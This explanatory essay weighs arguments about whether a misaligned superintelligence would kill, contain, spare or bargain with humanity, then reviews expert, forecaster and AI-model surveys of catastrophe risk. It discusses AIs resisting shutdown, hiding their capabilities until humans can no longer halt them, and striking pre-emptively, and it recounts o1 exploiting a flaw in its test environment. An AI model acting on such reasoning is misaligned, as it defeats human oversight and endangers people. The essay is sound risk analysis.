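A greater advantage over humans probably reduces the resources an AI would need to kill them, the resources it would need to contain them, and the expected loss from the danger they would still pose once contained. An early AI might have to use 50% of its resources to kill everyone, or 20% to contain them, with an expected loss of another 10% from the remaining danger. It would contain them, since 30% is less than 50%. A far stronger AI might need one billionth of its resources to kill everyone and three billionths to contain them. It would still kill them, because killing would take less, even though containment would use almost none of its resources.

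But when both options take so little, almost any other consideration can outweigh the difference between them. Paul Christiano made this point in a comment on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He guessed that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one in a billion chance of humans ever seriously inconveniencing it. Even a very weak preference about humans would then decide whether an AI spared or killed them, and Christiano meant this to include a slight preference for a world without people.

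A forecaster who accepts the two premises should therefore give little weight to the possibility that a very strong AI would kill people because they threaten it. But she can't conclude that it would spare them until she has also estimated how likely it is to have any reason to want them alive.

### The next superintelligence

Soares thinks humans would remain a serious threat to the AI even if they stood no chance against it themselves. Having just built one superintelligence, they could build another, which might be able to fight the first. To prevent that without killing anyone, the AI would have to effectively monitor everyone who might try, even as clever people worked to evade it. He expects this to be much harder than taking humans apart for materials.

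Readers proposed solutions that would take fewer resources. One claimed that several superintelligent guards for each human would use little energy compared with the person's own body. The AI society would already have such guards everywhere else, so it would only need more copies. Another suggested destroying human technology and leaving the humans, since eight billion people without technology are unlikely to build a superintelligence any time soon. He admitted that most people depend on global supply chains to stay alive. Destroying the technology would therefore kill billions through hunger and disease, though probably not everyone.

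A third reader thought the AI's own successors would be a greater threat to it, because it would be far better than humans at building new superintelligences and would have to make sure they shared its goals. This may be true, but, as someone replied, the AI could face more than one threat at a time.

The disagreement depends largely on how dangerous a much smaller rival AI would be. In another online exchange, one side argued that an AI with far more computing power than people could assemble on Earth wouldn't need to ban computers, because it could easily defeat anything they trained. An opponent was sure that an army of a billion soldiers would barely notice an army of a hundred, but not sure that an AI with a trillion times as much computing power would barely notice a smaller one. He added that the rival needn't be able to win, only to cause the first AI noticeably more trouble than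 killing all humans would, which he thought would take less than a day.

He also doubted that any guard could last forever. Given enough time, a genius might work out how to build an AI and find somewhere to run it that the guards had missed. If the chance of a successful escape is one in a million per century, an escape is practically certain over the sun's remaining five billion years or so. But while people remain contained, the AI's technology keeps improving, so a rival that could hurt it in the first century might be harmless in the tenth. If the chance of a dangerous escape starts at one in a million and halves every century, the total over all time is at most two in a million.

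The second assumption seems closer to what an expanding superintelligence would face, unless its technology soon reaches a limit that a rival could also reach. Soares's reply is therefore most convincing for the early years, when the AI is ahead but a new competitor might still catch up. Even then, killing humans would not remove the AIs that other companies had already built. Those AIs may be the greater danger to the first AI, and some of them might fight back if it attacked.

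### An AI that cannot afford to wait

Humans pose a greater threat to an AI with only a small advantage, and it has fewer nonlethal ways to stop them. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects less powerful AIs to kill a larger share of people because it would be harder for them to be sure of winning without doing so. Excluding deaths from the AIs' later industrial growth, he guesses that a takeover would kill about a quarter of humanity on average and have a 5% chance of killing everyone. Christiano also thinks that killing most people to win is most plausible for a weak AI. It might do so to carry out threats meant to make humans back down, or because it had no other reliable way to make them harmless.

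Greenblatt's readers disagreed about whether he had gone far enough. One argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity as a whole would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and competing AIs. Once people had built enough robots, the reader said, the AI could release a deadly virus to remove all these dangers at once and make the rest of its plan much easier to predict. The reader conceded that human coups are often fairly bloodless, but said that coup leaders usually need people to rule over and an AI would not.

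Greenblatt answered with the AI 2027 scenario, in which the AI gains control gradually as people give it a larger role. By the time it could kill everyone, doing so would hardly improve its chances of taking over. Killing many people earlier would only make the outcome less predictable and provoke a stronger response, while the AI could keep gaining power by waiting. An AI might also spare people because it needed human allies for a while.

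Whether the AI should wait before striking depends on how likely people are to shut it down or replace it in the meantime. Suppose it would have an 80% chance of success if it struck today and a 99% chance if it struck in a year. If people have a 10% chance of shutting it down or replacing it during that year, waiting gives it an 89% chance overall, so waiting is better. If they have a 30% chance, waiting gives it only 69%, so striking now is better. The two options are equally good when the chance of being shut down or replaced is about 19%.

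People have a related reason to hurry. Mohseni applies the idea from the study of war that a side whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. The declining side may therefore prefer to act while it still can. Humanity is the declining side here, and it might halt the AI for that reason even if both would do better under an agreement that the AI could be relied on to keep. An AI that foresees this could strike first or pretend to be less capable than it is. If it loses little by pretending and people are unlikely to notice, an AI that would rather avoid a risky war can hide its abilities until it no longer has much to fear.

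An AI has the strongest motive for a pre-emptive attack once it can win and survive without human workers, but before it can win so easily that humans hardly threaten it. This period may be short. A forecaster who expects AI to pass through this period quickly should give less weight to such an attack than one who expects several evenly matched AIs to remain in it for years.

A desperate AI might kill many people in self-defence, but it would have little reason to kill everyone. Humans could threaten it with missiles or rival AIs, but these require armies, factories and laboratories, which would stop working long before the last human died. As *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out, it isn't clear that killing 90% of people would improve an AI's chances more than killing 30%. Hunting down fishermen on remote islands would barely improve its chances.

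### What survives if humans do

If the AI contains people successfully, they stay alive but may be permanently disempowered. Many researchers regard that as an ethical catastrophe in itself, according to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025). Easy containment would not prevent this, since it means an AI can take away people's power without much trouble.

How much the argument should change an estimate depends on the outcome being estimated. The table covers the case of a misaligned superintelligence that could defeat humanity and sees humans only as a threat. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

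| Outcome | If killing is cheaper for the AI | If containment is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| It kills everyone | 60% | 10% |
| Some or all humans survive, permanently disempowered | 30% | 75% |
| Humans keep or regain control | 10% | 15% |
| **Existential catastrophe (first two rows)** | **90%** | **85%** |

The extinction estimate in the first column is 60%, well below 100%, because an AI can stop killing once the survivors are harmless. The 10% in the second column allows for mistakes and failed containment. Moving from the first column to the second cuts the estimate of extinction to a sixth but lowers the estimate of existential catastrophe by only five percentage points. Someone who gives a 60% chance that containment is cheaper would estimate a 30% chance of extinction (0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10%) and an 87% chance of existential catastrophe (0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 85%).

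The extinction estimate also depends on how long the containment lasts. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, AIs win a war and at first keep the survivors entertained with pleasant lives and AI companions. Meanwhile, the AIs secretly build enough robots to run the economy without humans. People don't notice because they are no longer allowed to investigate security matters. The AIs later dispose of them, so a forecast that stopped at the end of the war would wrongly count them as survivors.

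Disempowerment also might not always be a catastrophe. Carlsmith gave a 95% probability that it would be one, but notes that people who are optimistic about what misaligned AIs would do with the future will see less loss in disempowerment. The AIs might be conscious and happy, for instance, or share some human values. In the example above, the chance of permanent disempowerment without extinction is 57%. If the forecaster thinks only half of those futures would be existential catastrophes, her probability of existential catastrophe falls from 87% to 58.5%, while her estimate of extinction stays at 30%.

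## Judging whether it would leave, spare humanity or settle

An AI with nothing to fear from people might still want the land, metal and energy they use, since these would help with almost any large project. It could kill everyone while pursuing an unrelated goal, as a builder destroys an anthill when digging foundations. But it might also reach its goals without fighting humans. It could leave for space, where nearly all the matter and energy is. It could spare humanity because that would require giving up very little, or it could agree with people on how to share what both sides want.

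### Why going to space might not save the Earth

An AI that can build spacecraft might still exploit the Earth, even though the Earth is a tiny part of the solar system and the only planet where people would resist. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI indifferent to humans wouldn't have to choose between the Earth and space. It could use the Sun's energy and also burn the Earth's forests, as long as the forests yielded more energy than it used to collect them. An AI is also software, so it could send copies of itself to other planets while other copies stayed here. Its departure would protect people only if every copy left, or if those that stayed had no use for the Earth.

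What the AI built in space could also be fatal. To collect all of the Sun's light, it might build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar panels around the star. If the panels blocked the light that now reaches the Earth, the planet would freeze, even if the AI meant no harm. Christiano finds it more plausible that the by-products of rapid industrial growth would ruin the Earth's climate first.

The AI could leave a gap in the shell, and the sunlight it would lose is easy to calculate. At the Earth's distance *d*, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². The Earth, with radius *r*, blocks a disc with an area of π*r*². Its share of the light is therefore

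π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (*r* / 2*d*)².

Earth has a radius of 6,371 km and is 149.6 million km from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* compares sparing that light to a billionaire giving money to a stranger. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, had $170 billion, and the same share of his fortune is about $77. He could afford to send a stranger $77, but that is no reason to expect him to. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random things at $77 each, he could buy only about 2.2 billion of them, far fewer than the number of things available to buy.

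Yudkowsky adds that an AI that wanted people alive wouldn't need a large solar system to support them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Humanity's survival therefore depends much less on the size of space than on whether the AI wants to keep anyone alive.

An AI that was content with a few gigawatts would not enclose the Sun. Yudkowsky doubts that all superintelligences would be satisfied so easily, because companies earn more from AIs that pursue hard problems tenaciously and would replace any that didn't. His example is o1, a 2024 OpenAI model. In a security test, it had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test's own software, started the program and made it print the text. This is good evidence that training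 can produce persistence, but weaker evidence of an unlimited appetite for resources, since the task was complete once the model had the text. However, if there were many superintelligences, one with such an appetite would be enough to enclose the Sun.

### A price of a billionth or less

Christiano also thinks that an AI would give up almost nothing by sparing humanity, but he draws a more hopeful conclusion. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. If it could use its resources for ten billion years, it would lose roughly one part in 120 billion of that time.

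Yudkowsky's 4.5 ten-billionths falls within Christiano's range, so the two hardly disagree about the price. They disagree about whether an AI would pay it. Let *c* be the cost of sparing humans, as a fraction of everything the AI could otherwise have, and *w* the value it places on their survival, measured in the same way and including anything it would gain from them. It spares them if

*w* > *c*.

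If *w* is zero, the AI won't spare humanity when doing so requires any sacrifice. Reducing the sacrifice from a thousandth to a billionth helps only if *w* lies between those two values. The table shows how this limits the argument, using invented probabilities for a misaligned superintelligence that could easily kill everyone.

| What the AI wants for humans | Probability | Chance that it kills everyone |
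|---|---|---|
| Nothing either way | 40% | 90% |
| Their survival, slightly | 40% | 10% |
| Something incompatible with their survival | 20% | 80% |

The overall chance of extinction is 36% + 4% + 16%, or 56%. Making humans even easier to spare could remove at most the middle term, 4%. To lower the estimate much further, a forecaster needs evidence about what the AI would want.

Christiano thinks an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, which could fall short of extinction, and he argues against a figure like 99%. Another commenter gave a 50% chance that a takeover by a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-in-three chance that it would then kill everyone, which puts the chance of extinction after such a takeover at 33%. The same person later cut the 50% to about 20%. Such estimates change easily because they depend on an AI's very slight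 preferences.

### Whether it would care slightly

Christiano's case that an AI would care slightly about humans starts from human behaviour. Most people would give up far more than a trillionth of what they have for aims that bring them no material benefit, such as preserving the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in. For humanity as a whole, a trillionth comes to about $100 a year. An AI would also owe its existence to humans and would have dealt with them from the start. Christiano expects its preferences to form messily, so some concern for humans could arise in many ways. He could see the probability of such concern falling to 50%, but not to 10%.

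Another of Soares's readers suggested that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. That respect would give it a reason to leave existing humans alone, though no reason to create humans.

Soares thinks that making an AI care slightly about humans, and keep caring as it became more capable and reflected on its goals, would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But it might satisfy that concern by replacing humans with a version it liked better, and Soares wouldn't count the replacements as survivors. People who protect nature might similarly redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals.

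He also points out that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that the remaining horses are here because some people enjoy having them. If AIs felt about humans as people do about horses, the estimate for extinction could be low while the estimate for billions of deaths stayed high.

Other preferences would give an AI a reason to kill humans. It might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, be too impatient to accept a month's delay, or dislike people. Christiano thinks preferences of this kind are more likely to lead an AI to kill humanity than complete indifference is.

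Mohseni seems to contradict Christiano, because his model can require nearly perfect alignment from an AI that no longer needs people. The AI in this model gives a weight *a* to human welfare and 1 − *a* to its own output. If it would produce *k* units with all the resources, and humans need a share *x* to be as well off as before AI, then leaving them that share costs it *kx* units. It will do so only if *a* is at least

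*kx* / (*kx* + *b*),

where *b* is human welfare before AI, about 0.63 in the model's units. Suppose humans need 1% of the resources. An AI with a *k* of 100 must then give their welfare a weight of at least 61%, and one with a *k* of 10,000 a weight of at least 99.4%. But if better technology reduced the share humans need to a millionth, a weight of 1.6% could be enough even for the more capable AI. Mohseni warns that such numbers depend on the choice of units.

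Christiano and Mohseni therefore differ mainly about whether the share of available resources that humans need shrinks as fast as an AI's own uses for resources grow. Christiano compares the Earth with the resources of a whole universe, which makes human needs tiny. Mohseni points out that technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need only up to a point, while an AI with an open-ended goal can always use more.

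### Caution about who is watching

An AI that cared nothing for humans might still treat them well in case somebody was testing it. Christiano suggests that people who survived in some other future could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and give resources to those that behave kindly. An AI that believed it had won couldn't rule out being in such a simulation. If it saw a one in a million chance of this, and expected a reward worth 1% of everything it could otherwise have, its expected gain from sparing people would be one part in 100 million of that total. If sparing them took a billionth of the total, the expected gain would be ten times the loss.

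Such small probabilities can support almost any behaviour. The AI could also imagine observers who reward it for using the Earth efficiently, so it has a reason to spare people only if kind observers are more likely or offer more. Soares thinks an AI might plausibly store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but that wouldn't keep anybody alive on Earth in the meantime. One commenter objected that anyone who relies on helpful aliens has given up on solving the problem. This is a fair criticism of a safety plan, but it doesn't affect how likely the AI is to be cautious.

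### Trade with an AI that needs nothing

Ordinary trade might give the AI a less exotic reason to keep people alive. Economists have long known that two countries can gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything, a result they call comparative advantage. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each need 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
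|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours if Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs | 25 | 45 |

By analogy, a superintelligence that was better than humans at every job could still gain by leaving some of the work to them. But this follows only if both populations go on existing. Suppose a person's work is worth 3 units to the AI, and machines on the land that feeds her would produce 10. The AI can gain from trading with her, but it gains more by taking the land. Noah Smith, an economics writer, argues that comparative advantage may preserve well-paid jobs. But Mohseni reports that Smith accepts an exception if energy can be turned into computing power, because starving humans to make more AI could then be advantageous.

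In Mohseni's model of trade, an AI that doesn't care about humans will give them at most the share of its output that depends on their cooperation. If it could produce 70% as much without them, it will give them no more than 30%. This limit stays the same if the AI becomes ten times as productive both with and without people, but it falls to zero once the AI can produce just as much without them. Many people could lose out before then, because groups that offer the same thing will underbid one another. The owners of an irreplaceable chip factory might prosper while everyone else had nothing the AI would trade for.

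Mohseni cites Matthew Barnett's opposing argument that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have. But he expects an AI with an open-ended goal to want people's resources too, and it could get them without a war by outbidding people for land and energy.

### When several AIs compete

If several AIs compete for the same resources, one of them might have to give up far more than a billionth of those resources to spare humans. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. A society of AIs would lose almost nothing from a two-day delay, but a single AI could lose its share of the resources. If the delay lowered an AI's chance of winning everything by one percentage point, the AI would lose 1% of everything on average, which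 is ten million times a billionth. An AI that slightly preferred to keep people alive might not accept that loss.

Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. The fact that sparing humanity would take few resources should therefore be more reassuring to a forecaster who agrees with him on this point than to one who expects several evenly matched rivals, although Soares himself finds little comfort in it.

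### Deals that both sides prefer to fighting

People and an AI might also divide the resources by agreement. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), starts from the puzzle that wars are costly and yet keep happening. Suppose two people can share $100 if they agree on a split, or pay $20 each to fight for all of it with equal chances. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, if side A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost the two sides *c*ᴀ and *c*ʙ as fractions of what is at stake, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between

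*p* − *c*ᴀ and *p* + *c*ʙ.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, who co-wrote *AI Survival Stories*, applies this theory to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. Suppose an AI would win a war with probability 0.9, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.05 of the stakes by fighting, whoever wins. The AI can expect 0.9 − 0.05, or 0.85, from fighting, and humans can expect 0.1 − 0.05, or 0.05. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.85 and 0.95 of the stakes is therefore better than war for both.

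Such a deal would leave humans with 5% to 15% of whatever is at stake. Five percent of the solar system would be more than enough for everyone to live well, but 5% of the control over the world's governments and armies might amount to permanent disempowerment. A forecaster who expects a settlement therefore still has to judge whether its terms would be an existential catastrophe.

Goldstein restricts his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power, because a far stronger AI would have as little need to bargain with humans as humans have to bargain with ants. In Fearon's formula, its chance of winning would be close to 1 and its cost of war close to zero, so it would accept only deals that gave it nearly everything. Humans might still be able to live on the remainder if it were a billionth of the universe. But the formula gives only the range of deals that both sides would accept, and an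 AI this strong could insist on one that left humans nothing.

### Why today's deal may not hold

Fearon argues that rational states go to war mainly because they can't trust each other to keep a deal or because they have private information about their strength. He is less convinced that wars happen because the stakes, such as a throne, can't be divided, since the sides could usually add a payment or take turns. Powell (2006) argues that even these disputes lead to war because the sides can't commit to a deal.

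Commitment is difficult when one side is growing stronger. Suppose the AI's chance of winning rises from 0.9 this year to 0.99 next year. It will then expect 0.94 from fighting, so it will no longer accept a deal that gives it 0.90. Humans will expect less than nothing from fighting, so they would do better to surrender everything. A deal that gave the AI between 0.94 and 0.95 would still hold. But if the AI's new strength also cut its cost of war to 0.01, it would expect 0.98 from fighting, and next year it would reject every deal that humans would accept today.

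Humans who foresee this may prefer to fight at once. Suppose the resources yield the same amount every year for a hundred years, and a war today would decide who gets all of it. Fighting is worth 5% of the total to humans, even though they would lose nine times out of ten. If they make peace, the AI can give them at most all of this year's yield, which is 1% of the total. In later years it will leave them no more than 2% of each year's yield, which adds at most another 2% of the total. Peace is therefore worth at most 3% to humans, so they do better by fighting. Both sides would gain if the AI left humans 10% of the yield every year and kept the rest, but the AI can't bind itself this year to do that in later years.

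The example assumes that humans would lose only 5% of the stakes by fighting a war. If they thought war would probably kill them all, they might give in instead, and could be permanently disempowered without a war.

States have attacked rivals for similar reasons, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons. Goldstein expects the problem to be worse with AI because its abilities grow with computing power, sometimes improve suddenly and may eventually let it improve itself. Speed matters because the stronger side can make up for each small shift in power with a small concession, but may be unable to compensate for a large one in advance. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) likewise notes that peace among great powers may depend on avoiding abrupt shifts of power.

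Some bargains would change how much power each side has. If an AI agrees to an off switch, it becomes weaker and less able to resist the next demand. If humans let it improve itself, even in a limited way as a compromise, it becomes stronger and can ask for more.

Mohseni suggests that people build devices to commit an AI to future terms while they can still halt its development. Such a device would have to bind the AI even though it might later outthink whoever enforced the terms. But an early attempt would have a better chance, because the terms would reflect the bargaining power that humans still had.

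### When the two sides disagree about who would win

A deal can also fail because the two sides estimate the AI's chance of winning differently. Suppose the AI correctly puts it at 0.9, but humans put it at 0.6. The AI will refuse anything below 0.85, while humans will concede at most 0.65. With these costs of war, a deal is possible only if the AI's estimate exceeds the humans' by less than 0.10.

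The two sides could try to settle the matter by exchanging information, but Fearon points out that each can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength. Proving its strength honestly may also weaken the AI. If it showed people a flaw in their computer networks that it could exploit, they would repair it. An AI that fears being halted may hide its strength, and Mohseni shows that doing so can benefit even an AI with good aims, so concealment alone wouldn't prove that it was misaligned.

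Greater intelligence may not prevent negotiations from failing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that these failures come from the incentives to keep information private, and a more intelligent negotiator has the same incentives.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect unusually large disagreements between humans and AIs about who would win a war. They have never fought one, and nobody knows how to convert an AI's test scores into a chance of victory. Humans and AIs may also draw different conclusions from the same data. People who think of AI as a tool may assume that they are certain to win and so see no reason to negotiate.

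A war that began this way might still stop short of extinction. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies limit their wars by settling on conspicuous boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Each side observes the boundary because it expects the other to. Goldstein fears that many of these boundaries would be missing. An AI may have no civilians it wants protected in return for sparing human ones, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. He suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that the two sides would at least have a border to fight over.

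### Legal rights for AI

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose using the law to make peace more attractive. They argue that current law sets humans and misaligned AIs against each other. An AI is the property of a company, which has strong reason to switch it off or reprogram it if its goals differ from the company's. The AI expects this and so has reason to resist. Threatening to punish it would do little to deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

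Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack. In this invented example, the AI's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Humans keep the peace | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| AI attacks | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If humans keep the peace, the AI gets 4 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace. If humans attack, it gets 1 by attacking and 0 by keeping the peace. Humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1 each.

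A legal right not to be switched off might not remove the AI's reason to fight, because it would benefit the AI only at the expense of people, who couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more powerful. Salib and Goldstein want to give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might provide a cure for a cancer in return for computing time that it could use for its own goals. These contracts wouldn't include a promise not to exterminate the other side, since nobody would be left to enforce it. They would be ordinary bargains, repeated billions of times, and a war would end them.

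Suppose trade adds 2 to each side's payoff when both keep the peace. Each then gets 5 from peace and only 4 from a surprise attack, so neither has a reason to strike if it expects the other to hold back. If either side expects an attack, striking is still its better choice. Trade therefore makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, and Salib and Goldstein say these rights are "not a panacea".

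Trade must also stay valuable, because if the AI's gain from it falls below 1 in the example, attacking becomes the better choice again. Mohseni objects that the gains disappear as the AI stops depending on people. Salib and Goldstein reply that comparative advantage could keep human work valuable for longer than many expect, but they set aside the most capable AIs, which might need nothing from humans. Even large gains from trade don't always prevent war. Germany and Russia were major trading partners in 1914, and some historians think Germany fought partly to stop Russia from growing stronger.

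Property rights could also add to the shift in power that makes deals unstable. An AI that can own things may become rich legally, buy the factories and computers its former partners depend on, and then no longer need the law. Courts could restrain it only while somebody was strong enough to enforce their judgments. Mohseni argues that, once humans have lost that strength, the enforcer would have to be another AI or a constraint inside the AI itself. A forecaster who relies on legal rights to protect people after that point must therefore also estimate how likely the enforcer is to uphold those rights.

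## Asking experts, forecasters and AI models, and combining their answers

Researchers have collected estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe from AI scientists, specialists in risk and policy, superforecasters (people whose past forecasts have proved unusually accurate), members of the public and, recently, AI models. The groups' typical estimates range from under 1% to over 20%, partly because the groups were often judging different events.

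### The surveys and panels

AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023 for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). One question, which 1,321 people answered, asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without specifying a time frame. AI Impacts asked researchers the same question again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 people to take part in the later survey and analysed the answers of 1,580.

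In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts exchanged arguments about several dangers to humanity and estimated the probability of each. The tournament ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its results are now mostly of historical interest. The institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts. In the panel's ninth round, in May and June 2026, the institute asked about a catastrophe caused by AI. The threshold was the death of at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* report.

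In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts by AI models on a dashboard called AIRO. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that AIRO uses the four eligible models that score highest on an index of AI ability, with only one from each model family, and reports the median of their answers. Each model searches the web and submits its probabilities with a short rationale. The forecasts run weekly, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

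*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Its 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. They came from 37 countries, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 language models AI Impacts' question, word for word.

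| Who answered | When | Outcome | Deadline | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | none | 5% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | none | 10% |
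| Delphi experts | Late 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities kill over a million people, cost over $100 billion or do comparable damage | 2030 | 21.5% |
| Expert panel | May–June 2026 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.3%, 2%, 5% |
| AIRO's four models | September 2026 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.47%, 6%, 12.3% |
| 241 language models | November 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | none | 10% |

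The Delphi figure is a mean, while the figures from the surveys, the tournament and AIRO are medians. Means are usually higher because a few very high estimates can raise them a lot. The researchers' mean was 16.2% in 2023 and 18.3% in 2024.

### Estimates of different events

For 2030, the Delphi experts' estimate of 21.5% is about seventy times the expert panel's 0.3%, but one person could consistently hold both views because the studies asked about different things. The panel's definition of catastrophe requires some 800 million deaths, while a loss of $100 billion, less than Hurricane Katrina cost, is enough in the Delphi study. Saeri and colleagues warn that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equally severe, and that some experts may have thought mainly of money because it is easy to count. The 21.5% is also conditional on governments and companies adding no new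 safeguards against AI risks.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With practical safeguards in place, only five remained above 10%. The probabilities for the 24 risks can't be added up because the risks overlap. For example, an AI that helps somebody make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

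Unlike the panel's question, AI Impacts' question excludes a disaster that kills a billion people but from which humanity recovers, and includes a future in which everyone lives but nobody has any power. The researchers in 2023 and the panel in 2026 both arrived at 5%, but they were estimating the probability of different outcomes, and the panel's question had a deadline of 2100 while the researchers' had none.

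The expert panel and AIRO both gave forecasts for several deadlines. If the risk is constant between deadlines, AIRO's forecasts imply about 0.11% a year until the end of 2030, 0.29% a year from then until 2050, and 0.14% a year for the rest of the century. The models' forecasts therefore imply the highest yearly risk in the 2030s and 2040s. The expert panel's forecasts imply a much steadier risk, between about 0.06% and 0.09% a year throughout.

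### How wording changes the answer

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave a median probability of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up survey, the organisers showed people from the same sample some examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The new format lowered the median by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

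In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency of people who are uncertain to give estimates close to a number they have just seen. Lightning and lotteries suggest very small numbers, but percentages are also an anchor, since in daily life they nearly always lie between 1 and 100. At least one of the two medians must be wrong by orders of magnitude. The experiment doesn't show which, but it does suggest that most of these people had no settled credence.

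Experts' answers may depend less on how a question is worded. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, reporting on the 2023 survey, found that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording. That is a moderate effect, though none of the wordings asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance by 2042 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but a 50% chance only by 2098 that machines could fully automate every occupation. This is strange, because a machine that is better and cheaper at every task should be able to do every job. Different definitions may explain some of the 56-year gap, but Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers don't know why it is so large.

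Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, answered an AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that it didn't specify how or when AI would cause extinction, or what the AI could do. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it is important to know whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern. The survey should have given a date, but it didn't need to name a mechanism, because the probability of extinction by any one route is only a lower bound on the total.

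A forecast can be misreported even when the question was clear. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of the panellists would say, in 2030, that AI progress had most closely resembled a scenario called "rapid". The average answer was 23%. The institute's report first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, but the institute corrected the error after readers objected, as the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* records. The expected share of panellists choosing "rapid" is different from the probability that most of them will choose it. If every panellist were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", they would all give a zero chance that most of the panel would.

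### Who agrees to answer

Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts invited in December 2024 replied. Of the 1,489 people who answered some version of the extinction question, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%. The share among everyone invited would be about 5% if none of the people who didn't reply would have given a probability that high, and about 95% if all of them would have. The true share is surely well inside that range, but narrowing the range would require information about the people who didn't reply, not just a larger survey with the same response rate.

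AI Impacts invited authors from six academic conferences and journals to take its survey. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in these venues than they used to. It isn't obvious whether this raises or lowers the survey's estimates, because these researchers know most about the newest systems but also earn their living by building them.

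Self-selection can be much stronger in an audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who came to a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. They adapted AI Impacts' question, adding the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and offered ranges of probability to choose from. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median choice was 40–60% before Soares spoke and 60–80% afterwards. Of the 15 who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

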